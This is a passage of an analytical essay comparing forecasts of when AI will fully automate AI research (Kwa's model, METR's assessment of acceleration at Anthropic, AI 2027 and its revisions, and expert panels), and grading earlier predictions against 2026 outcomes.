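The middle row is close to the result of Kwa's full model, which he gives as mid-2032 in one place and late 2032 in another. In the full model, automation speeds up software progress, while harder problems and slower growth in staff and chips after 2029 slow it. Kwa found that *v* and *β* affect the date most. With *β* at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median is 2034.

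In Kwa's model, the date of full automation depends little on *α*, the share of progress that comes from labour, because computing power also grows quickly and capabilities would rise a long way even if AI contributed little to the research. Kwa puts *α* between 12% and 35%, far below the 55% in Greenblatt's formula for research speed. Automating 99% of the work would make research about 2.5 times as fast if *α* is 0.2 (100^0.2 ≈ 2.5), and nearly 13 times as fast with Greenblatt's 0.55.

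Three of Kwa's assumptions push the date later. The first is that growth never becomes faster than exponential on its own, as time horizons might if each doubling came more easily than the last. The second is that AI never automates everything, and the third is that extra work on automated tasks can't make up for a shortage of work on the rest. Kwa also leaves out superhuman research taste, which could make each experiment far more valuable.

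Even so, most runs produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will show superhuman AI researchers arriving before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. This seems a little strong when *v* and *β* are educated guesses, and he says he doesn't put much weight on the exact date. Testing the model against earlier years probably wouldn't help, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

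### How much do the two models really disagree?

Kwa wrote nine months before METR's report, and his model can be used to roughly estimate how much of the five-year gap the report explains. The calculation below is not an updated forecast from him.

In his model, AI speeds up software progress by (1/(1 − *f*))^*α*. Even with *α* at 0.35, the highest value he allows, a speedup of 1.7 requires AI to do at least 78% of the tasks. In the middle row of the table above, AI doesn't reach 78% until about March 2028. If METR's central estimates are right, Anthropic was well over a year ahead of Kwa's schedule in autumn 2026.

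Restarting Kwa's model from 78% in November 2026 moves its date for 99% from November 2031 to mid-2030. If effective compute also grows 1.9 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, to match the faster rise in Anthropic's index, the date becomes about October 2028, which is about a year away from the AI Futures dates.

Much of that last year of difference arises because the models forecast different milestones. On the same assumptions, AI would pass 90% of the tasks around June 2027 and then need about 16 more months to reach 99%. So the date of a superhuman AI researcher depends on what share of the work AI must do as well as people before a company would prefer it to the best human team, and neither model establishes that share.

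If Anthropic's acceleration were 1.3, AI's part in it would be about 1.24, which corresponds to 46% automation in Kwa's formula. That is slightly below the roughly 51% that the middle row already gives for November 2026, so his date wouldn't need to move. Most of the gap between 2027 and 2032 therefore depends on a measurement that can't yet rule out either date.

Different assumptions about a slowdown explain some of the remaining differences between forecasters. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and others don't say whether they do. A forecaster who gives 60% for 2027 without a slowdown, and a one-in-four chance of a slowdown long enough to delay the milestone to 2028, gives 45% overall. If Mowshowitz's "under 50% to happen, but not so far under" allows for a slowdown, it could mean almost the same as an AI Futures forecast of 60%, though he presents it as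 a disagreement.

### Why some forecasters moved

Before METR's report, Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher was around 2030, according to thezvi, and Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of one before 2029. Lifland and colleagues say the report was the largest single reason they changed their forecasts, although they also had other evidence.

Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI to begin automating AI research as it has already done in mathematics, with much faster gains in capability within a year or two. One of the two reasons Christiano gave for updating in the autumn, both quoted by Zvi, was how well AI systems were doing on research tasks in mathematics and computer science.

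His other reason was the report from METR and Anthropic. He points out that a measured doubling already includes "the effects of diminishing returns and compute bottlenecks," so if progress doubled, these evidently weren't strong enough to prevent it.

This is a strong argument about what has happened so far, but it can't rule out bottlenecks that only appear later. METR found no sign that one would appear in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident.

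The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also changed his forecast, to superintelligence by 2030, according to thezvi. In August he had interviewed Greenblatt about the claim that automating AI research could compress four or five years of progress into one. Patel treated this claim as separate from the question of whether AI research can be checked easily enough to be automated. A forecaster who changes their mind about either one can get a very different date for superintelligence. In November, Patel and Christiano also discussed the slowdown in revenue growth at a time when AI progress had supposedly doubled, which is awkward for the new forecasts.

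Ajeya Cotra's position is less settled. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), she said some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year," and that the debate urgently needs far more and better concrete evidence. A naive extrapolation can be alarming enough to justify collecting better data even if it isn't a good forecast.

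Greenblatt would also have good reasons to move his forecast earlier. According to thezvi, he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In the spring, he thought that at its current rate of improvement, AI was at least several years from using expensive computing resources as efficiently as top experts. The TasteVal results suggest that AI is closing this gap faster than he expected, at least in small experiments with visible scores.

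### Why others didn't

Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his forecast because he had already revised it. He argues that METR confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress and what the published scores suggested, so people who were shocked should have updated months earlier. This criticism is fair to anyone who had ignored the companies' statements, but less fair to those who had discounted them because the companies had something to sell, since an outside check is what should have changed their minds.

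Others thought the report couldn't support such a large change. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of the intelligence explosion who said the report "is missing too much" because of Anthropic's redactions. The objection is partly reasonable for the 80% attributed to AI, which Lifland and colleagues use directly to get their 1.7. If the true share were 40%, AI would have made progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

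In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses new data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does real work inside the companies. He finds that AI completes much shorter tasks there than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would suggest, and that the gap is growing. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than those forecasts implied.

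Naam is clearly right that AI does worse on real work than on benchmarks. It is less certain that AI is also improving more slowly on real work. OpenAI's success rates imply that the 50% time horizon on its research tasks doubled about every five months between March and October, which is close to the pace on METR's tasks. Naam's figure covers a shorter period and a higher success rate. Agents may be getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones, which would be a problem for anyone who wants to leave agents unsupervised.

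Naam's data and METR's report also describe different companies. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. And AI can speed up research before it can be trusted to work alone, which seems to have happened at Anthropic. So both accounts could be right about the present, but they suggest different futures. If AI stays unreliable on real tasks, progress could remain twice as fast for years without a superhuman AI researcher arriving.

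Naam's earlier objection concerns what happens after automation. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues put it at a little over half the strength required. Even if Naam is right, full automation could still come in 2027, because the research taste method gives that year while assuming no further acceleration. A weak loop would mainly lengthen the time between full automation and superintelligence.

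The dramatic forecasts also come from a small group of people who know one another's work well. Mother Jones notes, for example, that Christiano and Cotra are married. When several members of such a group move their forecasts to 2027 after reading the same report, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters. Mother Jones also notes that most of the AI safety community still thinks the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

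The larger panels give more independent views, but their latest published forecasts predate the report. An older pilot study by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute gives some idea of what might change their forecasts. In it, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. Both groups said that AI beating people at day-long research tasks would do little to change their estimates, since many already expected it by 2027. Evidence that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects would raise their estimates, but only to medians of 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.

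## How well have earlier forecasts held up?

Nearly all the forecast dates for fully automated AI research are still in the future, so nobody can yet say who was right. But many forecasters also made smaller predictions, about benchmark scores, revenue or how much AI would speed up its own development, and some of those can now be checked. Most of the errors in 2026 were underestimates, though several confident predictions by people at AI companies came true late or look unlikely to come true on time.

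### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project has the most detailed record. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. They later added a note that 2027 was the single year they thought most likely, while their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed.

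People took the scenario seriously partly because of an essay Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. More than a year before ChatGPT, he foresaw models that reason step by step, export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Kokotajlo and colleagues say the essay also got many things wrong. It became well known because it did well, so it probably makes his forecasting look better than a random sample of his predictions would.

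| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
| February 2026 | 2029 (full automation of coding) | Early 2030s (full automation of coding) |
| August 2026 | Before 2029 (superhuman AI researcher) | Around 2030 (superhuman AI researcher) |
| November 2026 | 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) | 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) |

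The forecast dates hardly changed between February and August, but the August dates are for a harder milestone. The forecasts had therefore begun to shift toward earlier dates before METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

In their August update, Lifland and colleagues wrote that their dates had moved slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident. Kokotajlo was struck that three ways of estimating when an automated coder would arrive gave him nearly the same answer. Lifland was glad he had distrusted the group's 2025 model, which gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, and had chosen 2030 instead. Less than three months later, both moved their forecasts to 2027, so agreement between methods was evidently a poor guide to how stable the forecast was.

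### Grading the scenario's pace

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the group's *AI 2027* scenario with what had happened in 2025, and put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, an event the scenario placed in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take 32 months and happen in December 2027.

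The individual results varied widely:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, so it gained only 2.5 of the expected 13 points.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the expected pace according to the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph the group had published, which contained an error.

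The total also depends on the averaging method. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly as expected. The group preferred to average over categories so that computing power wouldn't dominate the result.

The lowest grade, 17%, was for the speedup that AI gives to research on software. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the group attributes the low grade mostly to a changed estimate of the starting point. METR's trial of open-source developers, published after the scenario, suggested that AI had been helping less in early 2025 than the group had assumed. For example, if the scenario had the speedup rising from 1.3 to 1.6 in a year, but it actually rose from 1.1 to 1.35, progress would be 0.05 out of 0.3 (17%) measured from the assumed start and 0.25 out of 0.3 (83%) measured from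 the real one.

By August, Lifland and colleagues put overall progress at 70% to 90% of the pace they had forecast. Some of the increase came from dropping old predictions from the grading, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions. They calculated that at 75% of the forecast pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Their biggest error was about how much the public would care about AI, which has little to do with how fast AI improves. They had also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026 but saw no sign of this.

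### Behind schedule but moving faster

In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by an amount that the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. Both this result and their earlier grades can be right, because they measure different things. The grades describe how far AI had come since April 2025, averaged over many quantities, while the November comparison uses evidence from unreleased models to estimate how much AI was contributing to the current speed of progress at one company. AI can be behind the scenario overall and still be advancing faster than the scenario predicts for that date.

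In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If software research supplies half of all progress and growth in computing power supplies the rest, overall progress would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.9 = 1.45 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues get a clearly higher figure, 1.7, from METR's central estimates. But METR wouldn't be surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3. AI's part in that would be about 1.24, so the world would still be behind the scenario.

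Progress also looks slower on work that AI does alone. In Naam's comparison, OpenAI's agents handle far shorter tasks than the scenario predicted, though he calls the forecasters "stunningly accurate" in many other cases. The scenario seems to have underestimated how much AI could help people even while AI still made too many mistakes to work alone.

The group's forecasts for the end of 2026 won't resolve the question either, because METR's tasks can't reliably measure such long time horizons. The forecast 80% time horizon for that date is about three working weeks in one version of the group's model and about a year in a newer version.

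### Forecasters who expected too little

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her software forecasts already felt "much too conservative". METR's collection had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she found it hard to believe that agents would still fail at half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress.

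Her other predictions are harder to grade. During the summer, after AI systems had proved dozens of obscure theorems, she decided she had also been wrong to say that AI couldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. When she looked more closely for *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found that prediction ambiguous.

An older forecast by Cotra erred much further in the same direction. In 2020 she used trends in computing and algorithms to estimate when AI would become transformative. A retrospective by Scott Alexander, which a commenter quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that she had predicted spending and chip prices well but had expected algorithms to improve by 30% a year, when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement, and 200% to a 243-fold one. She had based the 30% figure on progress at an old image-recognition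 task where researchers had already found most of the easy gains.

This error matters for current forecasts because an elaborate model can depend almost entirely on one or two uncertain numbers. Thomas Kwa's model does too, even though it is simple.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also underestimated AI progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he thought AI would fully automate its own research before 2028 mainly if a large breakthrough broke the trend. At the time, he expected slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025. By spring, he wrote for Redwood Research that he expected progress to be "a decent amount faster" instead, because several models in a row had beaten his expectations.

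According to thezvi, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That forecast was far too low if METR's central estimates are right, but it is consistent with the low end of METR's range.

Larger panels also seem to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Wesney (2026), in *Futures of Intelligence*, cites a review of benchmark milestones from 2022 to 2025 in which superforecasters were too cautious, and a panel of 43 superforecasters who gave general AI a 12% chance of arriving by 2043. The Institute's superforecasters now give a median date of 2047, assuming general AI arrives before 2100. The panels and definitions may differ, but this looks like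 a large move towards earlier dates.

Some forecasters overestimated progress on at least one benchmark. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey whose respondents expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 81%. The same respondents underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. They probably follow AI more closely than a general panel does, which may explain why they were less cautious about the benchmark.

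### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on their own for days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which Greenblatt wrote in late 2025, proposes a test for this prediction. He thinks such systems could fully automate AI research and most remote white-collar work. If AI obviously can't do any of this by the start of July 2027, he will count the prediction as false. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%.

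Anthropic had given few intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt worked out what would have to happen along the way by compressing the remaining events of the *AI 2027* scenario into 60% of the time.

| Date | How much faster research engineers work | Engineering tasks that AI completes more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
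| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | AI does all or nearly all the engineering | All or nearly all |

Anthropic's staff estimated an uplift of about 4 in the spring and 12 in October, which would put the company ahead of this schedule. Kwa's more cautious estimate of about 2.5 for the second quarter is close to the schedule. But in October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 35% of research tasks that take people four to eight hours, while under the schedule AI would already be completing jobs that take people many months. Differences between the companies and in how they time tasks are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

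Greenblatt's main argument against Anthropic's prediction was that AI was improving too slowly for it to come true. METR's time horizons were on course to reach 16 hours at the end of 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least that by May. He also thought that AI wouldn't greatly speed up research until it was much more capable, and METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence against this. Even so, Anthropic's prediction will probably turn out to be wrong. At the end of November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still said that no AI system could create its own successor.

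Amodei's earlier forecast about code was also premature. He expected AI to write 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025, and perhaps essentially all of it by around March 2026. Greenblatt judged that the 90% forecast hadn't come true. In May 2026, Claude wrote just over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, which uses AI for coding more than most companies do. So Amodei was right that AI would write more of the code, but his 90% forecast was at least eight months early, even for his own company.

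### Other predictions that ran early or are still open

*Situational awareness a two year scorecard* graded a June 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. The scorecard left this prediction open because nobody had shown AI doing research from start to finish on its own. It rejected his claim that secret algorithms would give US companies a lasting lead, since Chinese models were only three to six months behind. AI revenue was well below what he had sketched, though it had exceeded other forecasters' expectations.

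OpenAI announced its "research intern" on schedule in September 2026, but it met the goal only by its own definition and measurements. A company can also direct its staff and computing power towards its own goal, so meeting it is weaker evidence of forecasting skill.

Metaculus users have moved one forecast later and another earlier. According to Wesney, in early 2026 they expected "weakly general AI" in February 2028 and a full general system in July 2033. By July, they expected the easier milestone six months later, in August 2028, and the harder one nine months earlier, in October 2032. It is hard to see what news would delay only the easier milestone, so details of the criteria, or a change in who was forecasting, may explain more of these shifts than new evidence about AI.

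### What experts expected from automated research

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters. The forecasters estimated the probability of a threefold acceleration, defined as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave it 20%, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%.

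If evidence showed that AI outperformed people on month-long research projects, the superforecasters would more than double their estimate, but the experts would hardly change theirs. The experts would raise their estimate much more if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers. They thought a threefold acceleration would then be more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained very sceptical.

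These probabilities may come to look too low. Epoch AI's index rose 1.9 times as fast after April 2024 as before. Multiplying that by METR's later speed-up estimates, 1.4 for all developers and 1.9 for Anthropic, gives a pace 2.7 to 3.6 times the one before April 2024. The comparison is very rough because index points aren't effective compute and the periods don't match exactly. The pace would also have to last two years. But a threefold acceleration over the 2018–2024 rate now looks more likely than 8%.

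The pilot had eight participants, too few to conclude much about experts in general. Only one had a doctorate in computer science, and some seem to have understood the definitions differently.

### Which forecasts erred in which direction

Forecasts of how quickly AI would improve on well-specified tasks in 2026 were mostly too low, especially those from broad panels and from people who extended long-run trends. Forecasts of when AI would do whole jobs without people were more often too early, and company leaders' forecasts were too early by the widest margin. The AI Futures Project overestimated progress in 2025, moved its dates later, and then underestimated progress in 2026.

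This pattern rests on few independent cases. Cotra, Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project all underestimated the same few models, which were released within a few months of each other. If three forecasters each had an even chance of guessing too low, independently of the others, all three would do so one time in eight. If their errors all came from one unexpected jump in capability, all three would guess too low half the time, and their shared mistake would be little evidence about forecasters in general. The case against the slower forecasters also depends partly on METR's estimate, which is uncertain.

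Anthropic's prediction will be one of the first about fully automated research to reach its deadline, but the outcome will be limited evidence about whose forecasts to trust. Suppose Anthropic's "we expect" meant a 50% chance, as Greenblatt assumes, while his own estimate was 6%. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by July 2027, someone who had trusted both equally should favour Greenblatt by only about 2 to 1 (0.94/0.5). If it has arrived, they should favour Anthropic by about 8 to 1 (0.5/0.06).
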